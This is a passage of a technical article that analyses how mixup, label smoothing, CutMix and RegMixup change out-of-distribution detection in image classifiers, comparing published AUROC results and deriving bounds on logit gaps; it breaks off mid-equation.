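The row for temperature scaling is odd. Thulasidasan and colleagues explain the low values by saying that the scaling reduces confidence on both known and unseen inputs, but that alone does not change AUROC. A new temperature can reorder some inputs, though usually not enough to lower AUROC by 24 points. Something else in the evaluation may have affected these figures. The paper does not name the score used to compute AUROC, but it was probably MSP, since the paper plots the highest softmax probabilities. It also gives a single figure per method, with no spread over repeated runs, which makes a gain of 2.7 points hard to interpret.

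### A loss on CIFAR in 2022

Pinto and colleagues tested two architectures on two training sets and averaged each result over five runs. Their test sets included Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. These are the AUROC values for ordinary training and mixup:

| Known classes | Unseen data | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, mixup | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, mixup |
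|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.61 | 83.17 | 88.61 | 84.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.00 | 87.53 | 93.20 | 89.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.44 | 84.02 | 87.82 | 84.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.06 | 78.37 | 79.33 | 77.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.68 | 78.68 | 82.45 | 76.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 80.99 | 80.61 | 79.89 | 80.14 |

Mixup lowered AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The average drop was 4.6 points for the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points for those trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with α = 0.1, AUROC went from 55.97 to 55.54. That difference is very weak evidence, because both networks were close to chance on the test set, ImageNet-O.

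One column of the table may contain a copying error. Both architectures have an AUROC of exactly 88.61 for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, and RegMixup's two values for the same test are also identical. Tiny ImageNet is an imperfect test for CIFAR-10 networks because the full set includes cats and dogs, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. Neither problem affects the largest drop, 8.5 points on SVHN.

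Poor training also does not explain why the WideResNet became worse at rejecting unseen classes. With mixup, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 96.1% to 97.0%, and its accuracy on artificially corrupted versions of the same test images rose from 76.6% to 81.7%.

### What could explain the conflict?

The two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | STL-10 test, 2019 | CIFAR tests, 2022 |
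|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 |
| α | 0.4 | 0.3, chosen for accuracy |
| Score for ordinary training | Probably MSP | Dempster–Shafer score, which ranks inputs as energy does |
| Score for mixup | Probably MSP | Entropy |
| Unseen data | ImageNet classes and noise | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, SVHN, Tiny ImageNet |
| Runs behind each figure | No repeats reported | Five |

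The value of α is unlikely to be the cause, because 0.3 and 0.4 produce very similar blends. However, α was tuned for accuracy, and the WideResNet's accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images varied by less than 0.1 points between α = 0.3 and α = 1, which gave almost no reason to prefer one of these values. Detection might have differed more between them, but the paper gives detection results only for the chosen value.

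The later paper has no test on noise, so the noise result does not conflict with it. On unseen classes, mixup gained 2.7 points in the 2019 ImageNet test but lost points on most of the later paper's CIFAR tests. The closest match to the 2019 test is Tiny ImageNet with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, where mixup lost 2.4 points with the WideResNet and 2.9 with ResNet-50. These results differ from the 2019 gain by about five points, and chance could account for part of the difference.

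The choice of scores does not explain mixup's loss, because using the same score for both methods would not have turned it into a gain like the one seen in 2019. Pinto and colleagues used whichever score suited each method best. For mixup they used entropy, because the Dempster–Shafer score gave worse results and would have made the loss larger. If they had used entropy for both methods, the loss would probably have been slightly smaller, because the two scores performed about equally well in most of their experiments.

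The training data may matter more. STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training photographs, a tenth as many as either CIFAR dataset. An ordinary network can overfit such a small set more easily, which gives mixup more to correct. VGG-16 is also an older design without the shortcut connections of the other two networks. Either difference could have helped mixup in 2019, but neither paper tested either one in isolation, so this is a guess.

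### A second result from 2019

Evidence against mixup had in fact appeared in the same year as the positive result. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, trained PyramidNet-200, a very deep network, on CIFAR-100 with a range of regularisers. One of them was CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label according to the area of the patch. They detected unseen inputs with MSP and measured the detection error, which is the error rate at the threshold that works best for each network. Lower is better in both columns:

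| Training | Detection error (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.05 | 8.00 |
| Label smoothing | 17.59 | 2.51 |
| Mixup | 39.09 | 7.89 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 28.56 | 15.20 |
| CutMix | 10.95 | 4.92 |

Mixup more than doubled the detection error while leaving ECE almost unchanged. The detection errors are averages over seven test sets, five of photographs and two of noise. Noise alone probably cannot explain the increase. If each test set has its own best threshold, no error can exceed 50%, since accepting or rejecting everything already achieves that. Even if the ordinary network had detected noise perfectly and the mixup network had done no better than chance on it, the average error on the photographs would still have risen from about 25% to about 35%.

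The effect depended heavily on the rest of the training recipe. When Chun and colleagues added ShakeDrop, which randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, the error was 19.76% without mixup and 22.92% with it. With both ShakeDrop and label smoothing, mixup lowered the error from 25.59% to 18.54%. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs, so I would not read much into a single row, though the doubling is hard to dismiss as chance.

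### Gains from variants of mixup

Some later papers report that a new form of mixup improves detection. This shows that mixup itself helps only when the comparison is with training without mixup. For example, if ordinary mixup lowers the detection score by five points and a variant lowers it by two, the variant is better than ordinary mixup but still worse than training without mixup.

MultiMix, for example, blends the features just before the last layer instead of the pixels, and it mixes a whole batch of images at once instead of two. Only the last layer has to process the blends, so MultiMix can use more than a thousand of them per batch with little extra computation. *Teach me how to Interpolate a Myriad of Embeddings* (Venkataramanan, Kijak and colleagues, 2022) claims improvements over the best existing mixup methods in several tasks, including the detection of unseen inputs. The 2023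 version, *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples*, makes the same claim. Both versions state a comparison with other mixup methods, not with ordinary training, so the claim could hold even if mixing made detection worse than ordinary training does.

CutMix compares much less favourably with ordinary training in Pinto and colleagues' results than in those of Chun and colleagues. In an appendix, Pinto and colleagues list CutMix results for the same 12 combinations of network, known classes and unseen data as above. CutMix's AUROC was higher than their figure for ordinary training in six combinations and lower in the other six. With SVHN as the unseen data, it was 5.5 points higher for a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, but 10.2 points lower for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

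They also tried a recipe common for vision transformers, which picks either mixup or CutMix at random for each training step. It did better than ordinary training in nine of the 12 cases, but scored 12.5 points lower in one of the other three. So the losses from plain mixup do not occur with every method that blends labels.

### A test with eleven detectors in 2026

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) make a newer comparison in the appendix of *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*. The paper is mainly about HCM, a method in which a network predicts the length and direction of its output separately. The direction vector should have length 1, and HCM treats any departure from that as a sign of uncertainty. To find out whether mixup helps both HCM and other methods, the researchers trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup. The unseen data came from CIFAR-100,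 Tiny ImageNet, SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), a set of textures and Places365 (photographs of scenes).

The table shows the average AUROC over these six test sets for eight of the eleven detectors. ODIN applies a high temperature and slightly alters each image before taking the highest softmax probability. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each class.

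| Detector | Ordinary | Mixup | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.05 | 84.44 | −3.61 |
| ODIN | 87.30 | 66.35 | −20.95 |
| Energy | 88.74 | 73.40 | −15.34 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 88.40 | 86.61 | −1.79 |
| Ensemble | 90.20 | 91.16 | +0.96 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.55 | 91.31 | +1.76 |
| KNN | 91.26 | 93.80 | +2.54 |
| HCM | 85.04 | 90.30 | +5.26 |

With mixup, the energy score's AUROC fell most on SVHN, from 85.4% to 55.4%, which is close to chance. FPR95 rose from 37% to about 78% for MSP but fell from 31% to 28% for KNN.

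Choi and colleagues have an interest in finding large losses for other detectors, because they argue that mixup suits the geometry of HCM and brings no general benefit to other detectors. Samsung Electronics funded the work and employs four of the six authors. However, in their own table KNN, a competing method, gains from mixup and stays ahead of HCM.

Some of the paper's numbers are also inconsistent. HCM's gain is 6.38 points in the text but 5.26 in the table. KNN's average over the six test sets rises from 91.08 to 92.81, so its gain should be 1.73 points, not 2.54. Another detector, fDBD, which is not in the table above, fell to 20.5%. This is so far below chance that the score must still have separated the two groups but ranked them the wrong way round, which may point to a fault in the implementation. The paper also describes two forms of mixup, one that blends the usual pairs of images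 and one that blends 20. If the competing detectors were tested on the second form, their results would be weaker evidence about ordinary mixup.

Even so, the drop for MSP fits the earlier findings. It was 3.0 points with CIFAR-100 as the unseen data, while Pinto and colleagues found drops of 4.4 and 5.4 points when they used the best-performing score for each method.

### Does high entropy explain the loss?

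Pinto and colleagues argue that a network trained with mixup makes high-entropy predictions for almost every input, so its uncertainty no longer distinguishes unseen inputs from known ones. As evidence, they report higher entropy on blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images.

That experiment used only images from known classes, so it covers only half of the argument. If mixup raised the entropy of known and unseen inputs without changing their order, as it does in the two-class model of Zhang, Deng and colleagues, detection would stay the same. To explain worse detection, one has to show that entropy rises more for known inputs than for unseen ones, or at least that more known inputs end up with higher entropy than unseen ones.

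Underconfidence cannot fully explain why mixup harms detection. On CIFAR-100, the temperatures fitted to the mixup networks were above 1, so these networks were still overconfident on the known classes. Mixup nevertheless lowered AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the unseen data, from 81.06 to 78.37 for the WideResNet and from 79.33 to 77.02 for ResNet-50.

Underconfidence could still be part of the reason AUROC fell. The average drop was more than twice as large for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where mixup did make them underconfident. But the two datasets differ in other respects, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks started from a higher AUROC, so it had further to fall. The drop also wasn't larger for CIFAR-10 in every case. ResNet-50 lost 5.6 points on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100, but only 3.8 points after training on CIFAR-10.

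The results of Chun and colleagues also fit this explanation poorly. Adding label smoothing to mixup almost doubled ECE and, in their view, made the network's confidence too low. If low confidence harmed detection, the detection error should have risen too, but it fell from 39.09% to 28.56%.

The 2026 figures suggest looking at the logits instead. Unlike MSP and entropy, the energy score depends on the logits' overall level. If mixup's only harm were to spread the probabilities more widely, one would expect MSP to suffer about as much as energy. In the test by Choi and colleagues, energy lost more than four times as much as MSP, which points to changes in the size of the largest logits that entropy does not capture.

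## Why can soft targets weaken detection?

Mixup changes the images and the labels together, so it is hard to tell which of the two changes affects the largest logits. Label smoothing changes only the labels. It replaces each one-hot target with

$$t_c = (1-\beta)\,y_c + \frac{\beta}{K}$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, $K$ is the number of classes, and $\beta$ sets the strength. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the right class and 0.01 for each of the other nine. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced the method and reported a gain of about 0.2 percentage points in accuracy on ImageNet. Its purpose was to stop the largest logit from growing far above the rest. But a large top logit is also what MLS and similar detectors treat as the sign of a known class.

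### A limit on the logit gap

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the target. In the ten-class example the right class should then be 91 times as probable as any other, which happens when its logit is $\log 91$, or about 4.5, above the others. The general formula for the best gap is

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{K(1-\beta)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best gap is 3.7 for ten classes at $\beta = 0.2$ and 9.1 for a thousand classes at $\beta = 0.1$, while a one-hot target sets no limit on the gap. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) also describes a bounded target gap that shrinks as the smoothing gets stronger.

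Real networks come close to this value. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) measured the gap between the largest output and the average of the rest in two versions of a ResNet-50, one trained with label smoothing and one without. With label smoothing, the gaps centred on the theoretical value and extreme gaps were rarer.

*The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) analyses the effect in linear classifiers. Soudry and colleagues had proved that, without smoothing, the weights of such a classifier grow without limit when the classes are separable. Smoothing gives each example a finite logit at which its loss is lowest, and training gathers the logits as tightly as possible around that value. Test examples' logits also gather there, but more loosely.

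The loss directly limits only the differences between logits, but in practice this also limits the largest logit, which MLS uses. The gradients of the loss with respect to an image's logits add up to zero, so gradient steps do not change the sum of the last layer's class weights, and weight decay shrinks the initial sum. An image's logits therefore average close to zero. With ten classes, a gap of 4.5 between the largest logit and the others puts the largest at about 4.1.

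### More accurate weights that detect less well

Torchvision, a widely used software library, offers two sets of trained weights for many of its networks. The newer set, v2, comes from a longer training recipe that adds label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and several other changes. In 2025, Xiong and colleagues reported that the v2 weights are more accurate but usually worse at detecting unseen classes. For ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy rises from 76.18% to 80.92%, but the AUROC of MLS falls from 83.02 to 72.84 and its FPR95 rises from 53% to 85%.

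How much detection weakens depends greatly on the score. These are AUROC values for the two ResNet-50s, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data. GEN is a score similar to entropy, computed from the softmax probabilities.

| Score | v1 | v2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 80.64 | 79.91 | −0.73 |
| GEN | 83.31 | 82.46 | −0.85 |
| MSP | 80.63 | 77.01 | −3.62 |
| MLS | 83.02 | 72.84 | −10.18 |
| Energy | 82.68 | 52.88 | −29.80 |

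The limit on the logit gap may explain why the energy score ends up close to chance. With a thousand logits that average zero, the energy score cannot be below $\log 1000$, or 6.9, and for an image whose output exactly matches the smoothed target it is 9.2. This range is narrow, and an image can score near the top of it without one logit being clearly larger than the rest. For example, if an image's logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, its energy score is about 8.9 even though its largest logit is only about 6.5. In an ordinary network, the largest logit can grow until the other 999 barely affect the energy score.

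Other architectures show the same pattern to different degrees. With MLS, a wide version of ResNet-50 falls from 83.9 to 67.4, while MobileNetV2 falls only from 80.4 to 77.3. On near-OOD data, MobileNetV2 improves slightly, from 72.0 to 73.9.

### One training change at a time

The v1 and v2 weights differ in too many ways to show which change weakened detection. Xiong and colleagues therefore trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and added one part of the v2 recipe at a time to the v1 recipe. Each result is an average over three runs. Two parts of the v2 recipe change the image but not its label. Random erasing blanks out part of the image, and TrivialAugment applies a randomly chosen transformation, such as a change of brightness.

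| Training | AUROC, MLS | AUROC, KNN | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 recipe | 87.01 | 86.54 | 86.37 |
| + random erasing | 86.76 | 85.78 | 86.54 |
| + TrivialAugment | 86.79 | 85.75 | 87.04 |
| + twice as many epochs | 87.02 | 86.53 | 87.01 |
| + averaging of the weights over time | 87.79 | 86.37 | 86.40 |
| + label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 84.00 | 86.26 | 86.87 |
| + mixup, α = 0.2 | 86.48 | 86.12 | 87.11 |
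| + CutMix, α = 1 | 82.45 | 85.15 | 86.30 |
| + mixup and CutMix | 85.09 | 85.58 | 86.86 |
| Full v2 recipe | 81.96 | 86.62 | 88.08 |

With MLS, only the changes that soften the labels cost more than half a point. Xiong and colleagues attribute the loss to label smoothing and mixup, but in their main text "mixup" means mixup and CutMix together, as in the torchvision recipe. Plain mixup cost only 0.5 points at α = 0.2, and CutMix cost 4.6. (One table in the main text also lists 84.00 for mixup, which is really the result for label smoothing.)

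Plain mixup did more harm when the blending was stronger. Its AUROC was 84.70 at α = 1 and 81.82 at α = 10, but accuracy also dropped to 82% at α = 10, so a generally worse classifier may explain part of the lower AUROC. The strength of label smoothing mattered less than the paper claims. AUROC was 84.00 at $\beta = 0.1$, 84.54 at 0.25 and 84.72 at 0.5, and only the extreme value of 0.95 reduced it further, to 81.30.

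Results on the CIFAR datasets also suggest that soft labels weaken detection, though which method does more harm varies by dataset. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUROC of MLS by 5.2 points, and mixup combined with CutMix lowered it by 2.7. On CIFAR-100, the drops were 1.0 and 5.2 points, respectively. TrivialAugment, which does not change the labels, raised the AUROC by 4.4 points on CIFAR-10.

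### Does a soft target lower the largest logit?

Xiong and colleagues explain these results with two propositions. The first is that label smoothing and mixup raise the largest logit less at each training step than ordinary training does.

For label smoothing this follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss $L$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = p_c - t_c$$

Gradient descent moves a logit in the opposite direction, so the push on the right class's logit is proportional to $t_y - p_y$. Suppose a network with ten classes gives the right class a probability of 0.5. The push is 0.5 with a one-hot target and 0.41 with a smoothed one. At a probability of 0.95, the one-hot target still pushes the logit up by 0.05, but the smoothed target pushes it down by 0.04. The difference is always $\beta(1 - 1/K)$, which is 0.09 here. (Xiong and colleagues print the uniform part of the target as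 a vector of ones, which would make the target add up to more than 1, but their proof uses the usual $1/K$.)

The argument holds only when the largest logit belongs to the labelled class. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the target for "dog" is 0 in ordinary training and 0.01 with label smoothing, so smoothing pulls the mistaken logit down slightly less. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) links this weaker suppression to poorer failure prediction.

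The proof also ignores the other logits' gradients, which change the largest logit through the features that all classes share. Xiong and colleagues justify this by saying that the gradient of the largest logit is much bigger than any other. It is bigger than each other gradient, but because the gradients add up to zero, it is no bigger than the others combined. The result is therefore best read as a tendency of single training steps.

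Mixup is harder to handle, because ordinary training computes its loss on a clean image and mixup computes its loss on a blend. Subtracting one gradient from the other compares logits at two different inputs. To get around this, the proof borrows an approximation from Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*. It replaces the mixup loss with the ordinary loss on the clean image plus the term

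$$z_y - \sum_c p_c z_c$$

which is the right class's logit minus the average logit, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Zou and colleagues derive it for small mixing weights, for images that average zero, and for networks whose output grows in proportion to their input. They also multiply the term by a factor that depends on α and equals 0.14 at α = 0.2. Leaving this factor out, as Xiong and colleagues do, does not affect the sign of the result.

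Even with the approximation, the claimed inequality doesn't always hold. With two classes, the extra term equals the logit gap times the probability of the wrong class. It grows until the gap is about 1.28, where confidence is 0.78, and then shrinks because the probability of the wrong class falls faster than the gap grows. So above a confidence of 0.78, reducing the term makes the network more confident. At a confidence of 0.9, the quantity that should be non-negative under the proposition is −0.098. Xiong and colleagues remark that such terms are close to zero for correct predictions. That is fair for very confident ones, but the sign is still wrong, and late in training a network is confident and correct on most of its images.

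For mixup, a simpler comparison works if both labels belong to the same blend. If a blend is 70% cat and 30% dog, the target for "cat" is 1 with the hard label of the heavier image and 0.7 with the blended label, so the blended label reduces the push on the cat logit by 0.3. This is consistent with the test by Thulasidasan and colleagues in which mixup's calibration benefit disappeared once the blends had hard labels. However, the comparison applies to blends, and the effect on clean photographs depends on how the network generalises from those blends.

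On clean photographs from ImageNet-200, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing and the combination of mixup and CutMix clearly lowered the average largest logit, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it.

### When falling logits change the ranking

Lower logits make detection worse only if they change how the images rank. This can happen when known-class images lose a larger share of their largest logit than unseen-class images do. Suppose the largest logit is 20 for a known-class image and 15 for an unseen-class image. If the first falls by 40% and the second by 15%, they become 12 and 12.75, and the unseen-class image ranks higher.

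The second proposition generalises this example. Let $r_i$ be the share by which the largest logits of ID images fall and $r_o$ the share for OOD images. An ID image that ranked above an OOD image stays above it only if the OOD logit was at most

$$\frac{1-r_i}{1-r_o}$$

times the ID logit. In the example this ratio is 0.6/0.85, or about 0.71. Pairs in which the OOD logit was between 71% and 100% of the ID logit change places, and AUROC falls by the share of such pairs. An OOD logit of 14 would have stayed just below the ID logit, at 11.9 against 12.

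The proof is sound if $r_i$ and $r_o$ are constants with $r_o < r_i < 1$ and the ID logits are not negative. Xiong and colleagues checked the last condition on ImageNet-200. They also extended the proof to falls that vary from image to image, but this requires the smallest fall among ID images to exceed the largest among OOD images, which is unlikely with real photographs. In the measurements, the average fall was greater for ID images than for OOD images with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix. This makes the explanation plausible, but averages alone do not determine AUROC.

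Neither proposition explains why the largest logit should fall more for known-class images. Part of the reason may be that it starts higher. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that ID images have a higher largest logit on average than OOD images, and lower remaining logits, which is why MLS works. A limit on the logit gap should mainly affect the highest logits. However, a smaller scale alone would not change the order of the scores.

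The clustering that Beck and colleagues describe could help explain why soft targets weaken detection. In an ordinary network, a photograph with every typical feature of a cat can have a much higher cat logit than one with only a few of them. With label smoothing, training pushes a logit back down once it passes the target, so extra evidence for a class no longer raises its logit. An unfamiliar animal that shares some features with cats may then get nearly as high a cat logit as a real cat, so that small irregularities determine which ranks higher. This is a conjecture, since their theory deals only with known classes.

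Xiong and colleagues compared the largest logits of clean, blended and unseen-class images. The more evenly they blended two images, the harder it was to tell the blends from unseen classes. Training with mixup also made the blends harder to tell from clean images. If blends resemble unseen classes, a network that is worse at telling clean images from blends will probably also be worse at telling clean images from unseen classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes a similar assumption by modelling the features of unseen classes as a mixture of two known classes plus noise, but unseen classes need not lie between known ones.

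### Why the features lose less than the logits

The last layer computes the logits from the features as $z = Wf + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are its weights and offsets. If the features of known and unseen classes overlap, the logits cannot separate them, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out. Even when the features separate the two groups, the largest logit may not, because it reduces hundreds of feature values to one number.

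The ImageNet-200 results fit this. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC of KNN by 0.3 points and that of MLS by 3.0. The full v2 recipe slightly improved KNN. Retraining only the last layer with ordinary labels restored the v2 ResNet-50's MLS result to the v1 level, so much of the damage must have been in that layer. Xiong and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that the effect of the soft labels weakens as it passes back from the logits to the earlier layers.

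The logits may have kept more information about unseen classes than the MLS results suggest. GEN uses the same logits as MLS and energy, yet its score fell by less than a point on the v2 ResNet-50, and it still detected unseen classes better than KNN. The information remained in the relative sizes of the logits. The contrast was smaller on ImageNet-200, where label smoothing lowered GEN's score by 2.1 points.

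Label smoothing can even improve distance-based detection. In *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2021) averaged the distance from an image to its nearest training image over several layers of a network. Smoothing shrank this distance for both known and unseen classes, but more for the known ones, so the relative gap between them grew. With SVHN as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unseen data, AUROC rose from 72.2% to 85.5%.

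AUROC also rose in most of the other tests. In several of them, smoothing helped even when the distances were measured between whole lists of logits. For a network trained on pictures of clothing and tested on Japanese characters, smoothing raised AUROC in the logit layer from 92.7% to 97.3%. Pulling logits towards a common target seems to harm a score based on unusually large logits, but it can help a score based on distance from the cluster.

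However, these networks were small, and some detected poorly with or without smoothing. The one trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 38% on SVHN, which is worse than chance. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Xiong and colleagues found that label smoothing barely changed KNN's score (91.8 before and 91.6 after), and on CIFAR-100 they found that it lowered the score by 1.3 points.

### The probabilities of the incorrect classes

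In *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, Lee and Cheon (2020) argue that whether soft targets harm detection depends on how they divide probability among the incorrect classes. Lee and Cheon first trained 40-layer WideResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different strengths of label smoothing. Every strength lowered AUROC, including those that gave the best calibration and improved accuracy. On SVHN and CIFAR-10 the decline became steep once the smoothing was strong enough to make calibration worse again.

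They explain this by comparing label smoothing with outlier exposure, a method that fine-tunes a classifier on additional images from other datasets and trains it to give every class the same probability on them. The label-smoothing loss can be written as

$$(1-\beta)\,H(y,p) + \beta\,H(u,p)$$

where $H$ is here the cross-entropy between a target and the prediction $p$, and $u$ is the uniform distribution. The second part is the loss that outlier exposure applies to unfamiliar images, but label smoothing applies it to the known ones. *AOE* (2026) shows what a step towards the uniform distribution does. It changes the gap between two logits in proportion to the difference between their probabilities, and always in the direction that makes the gap smaller. Outlier exposure shrinks the gaps on unfamiliar images, which helps to tell them apart, while label smoothing shrinks them on the images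 whose gaps should stay large.

The comparison is loose because a target of 0.91 is still far from uniform and favours the right class. It also implies that any smoothing should worsen detection, whereas Chun and colleagues found a slightly lower detection error with label smoothing.

Lee and Cheon's second, more informative experiment uses distillation, where a teacher network's probabilities serve as the student network's targets. These targets are also soft, but they differ from picture to picture. For a cat photograph, a teacher might assign 0.07 to "dog" and 0.001 to "truck", whereas label smoothing would assign 0.01 to both. Students of ordinary teachers detected unseen classes about as well as their teachers did, so soft targets alone had not made detection worse.

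Lee and Cheon then improved some of the teachers with outlier exposure and trained new students on the known classes only. The students still learned the teachers' better detection. One teacher, which had seen Tiny ImageNet during outlier exposure, had an AUROC of 84.3% on handwritten digits. Two of its students reached 91.0% and 93.3%, one of them with a different architecture. On SVHN, the teacher and students all scored between 94.2% and 94.5%. Outlier exposure lowered the CIFAR-10 teacher's accuracy from 95.12% to 94.74%, but its student reached 95.10% and was better calibrated than the original network.

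The near-perfect results on Tiny ImageNet itself are weaker evidence, because the teacher had trained on images from that dataset. The students saw no unfamiliar images themselves, but they depended on a teacher that had. Lee and Cheon leave open how to construct such targets without that kind of teacher.

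## What does RegMixup change?

Label smoothing and mixup soften the targets even for images that a network should classify with confidence. RegMixup, which Pinto and colleagues proposed in 2022, keeps one-hot targets for ordinary images and adds a separate loss for blended ones. A network can then learn to give a confident prediction for an image of a cat and an uncertain one for a blend of a cat and a dog.

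### The loss and the algorithm

For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, and a blend $\tilde{x}_i$ with blended label $\tilde{y}_i$, RegMixup minimises

$$\text{CE}\bigl(y_i, p(x_i)\bigr) + \eta\,\text{CE}\bigl(\tilde{y}_i, p(\tilde{x}_i)\bigr)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy between a target and a prediction, $p(x)$ is the network's softmax output for the input $x$, and $\eta$ sets the weight of the mixed term. At $\eta = 0$ this is ordinary training. When $\eta$ is very large, the clean term hardly matters and the method approaches plain mixup.

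Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and draw one $\lambda$ from the Beta distribution for the whole batch.
2. Give every image a random partner from the same batch, and blend the images and their labels with this $\lambda$.
3. Run both the clean and the blended images through the network, add the two losses with weight $\eta$, and update the weights.

RegMixup adds mixed images to the clean ones, so with a batch of 128 images the network processes 256, and each step takes more computation than in ordinary training. Plain mixup replaces the clean images with mixed ones, and Zhang and colleagues say it adds little or no overhead. After training, a RegMixup network takes no more computation to run than any other single network, whereas an ensemble takes more with each member added.

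RegMixup's extra computation could explain some of its effects, but longer training alone probably does little for detection. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, doubling the number of epochs left the AUROC of MLS unchanged.

### One distribution made of two

Pinto and colleagues also describe RegMixup as training on a mixture of two data distributions. With probability $\gamma$ the network gets a clean example, and with probability $1-\gamma$ it gets a blend. The average loss is then $\gamma$ times the clean loss plus $1-\gamma$ times the mixed loss. Dividing the RegMixup loss by $1+\eta$ gives the same expression, with

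$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1+\eta}$$

so $\eta = 1$ means that clean and blended images count equally. The division changes the size of the loss but not the weights at which it is lowest. (With weight decay it does matter slightly, because a larger loss makes the penalty on large weights count for less.)

A clean image is a blend with $\lambda = 1$, so RegMixup is mixup with a different distribution of $\lambda$, in which a share $\gamma$ of the draws are exactly 1. The table compares a typical mixup setting with a typical RegMixup setting, using the Beta distribution figures given earlier.

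| Share of the training loss's weight | Mixup, α = 0.3 | RegMixup, α = 20, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0% | 50% |
| Blends in which one image has over 90% of the weight | 57% | almost none |
| Blends with λ between 0.4 and 0.6 | 9% | 40% |
| All other blends | 34% | 10% |

RegMixup mostly removes the blends of intermediate difficulty, in which the second image is present but faint, and trains on clean images and obvious blends of two images.

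### Why the clean images allow stronger blending

At $\alpha = 20$, plain mixup trains a network almost entirely on blends of two images, but the network is tested on single images. This mismatch lowered mixup's accuracy on held-out images, so when Pinto and colleagues searched for the most accurate setting, they chose values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The same search for RegMixup led them to 10 or 20. A large $\alpha$ did not lower RegMixup's accuracy because half of its loss still came from single images like those in the test.

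The weight $\eta$ of the mixed term mattered little, and $\eta = 1$ worked well. Later work has kept these values. *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection* (2023) describes RegMixup with $\alpha = 10$ and says that $\gamma$ is usually 0.5. At $\alpha = 10$, 63% of the mixing weights drawn lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and only about 2% give one image more than 75% of the weight.

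Strong blending also keeps soft labels off images that look clean. Plain mixup caps a network's confidence because it attaches soft labels to blends whose second image is too faint for the network to detect. RegMixup at $\alpha = 20$ produces almost no such blends, so images that look clean have one-hot targets and the cap disappears.

The one-input logistic classifier from the discussion of mixup had a confidence of 0.97 on clean inputs when trained with mixup at $\alpha = 1$. Adding the clean term with $\eta = 1$ raises this to 0.99, and also raising $\alpha$ to 20 makes it 0.995. The confidence stays below 1 because a single slope has to fit both clean and mixed inputs. A deep network is more flexible and can fit both more closely.

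RegMixup also reduced overconfidence in real networks without making them underconfident. In all five cases tabulated earlier, its fitted temperature was above 1 but lower than that of ordinary training. Mixup, by contrast, made the CIFAR-10 networks underconfident.

Strong blends may still do some harm that the clean term doesn't remove. In *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 epochs without other data augmentation. The mixup network's test accuracy began to fall after about 200 epochs, while the ordinary network's did not. They argue that some blended labels are wrong, for example when a blend of two classes looks like a third, and that a network trained for long enough fits these errors. They studied plain mixup. RegMixup also trains on clean images with correct labels, which should limit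 the damage, but it uses heavy blends, whose contents are the hardest to identify.

### Does the mixed loss raise entropy?

Pinto and colleagues argue that, with $\lambda$ near 0.5, minimising the mixed loss amounts to maximising "a soft proxy to entropy" over the two blended classes. RegMixup would then penalise entropy collapse, meaning near-certain predictions on blended inputs. The loss has no term for the entropy of the prediction, however, so any such penalty has to come from the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

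$$\text{CE}(\tilde{y}, p) = H(\tilde{y}) + \text{KL}(\tilde{y}\,\Vert\,p), \qquad \text{KL}(\tilde{y}\,\Vert\,p) = \sum_c \tilde{y}_c \log\frac{\tilde{y}_c}{p_c}$$

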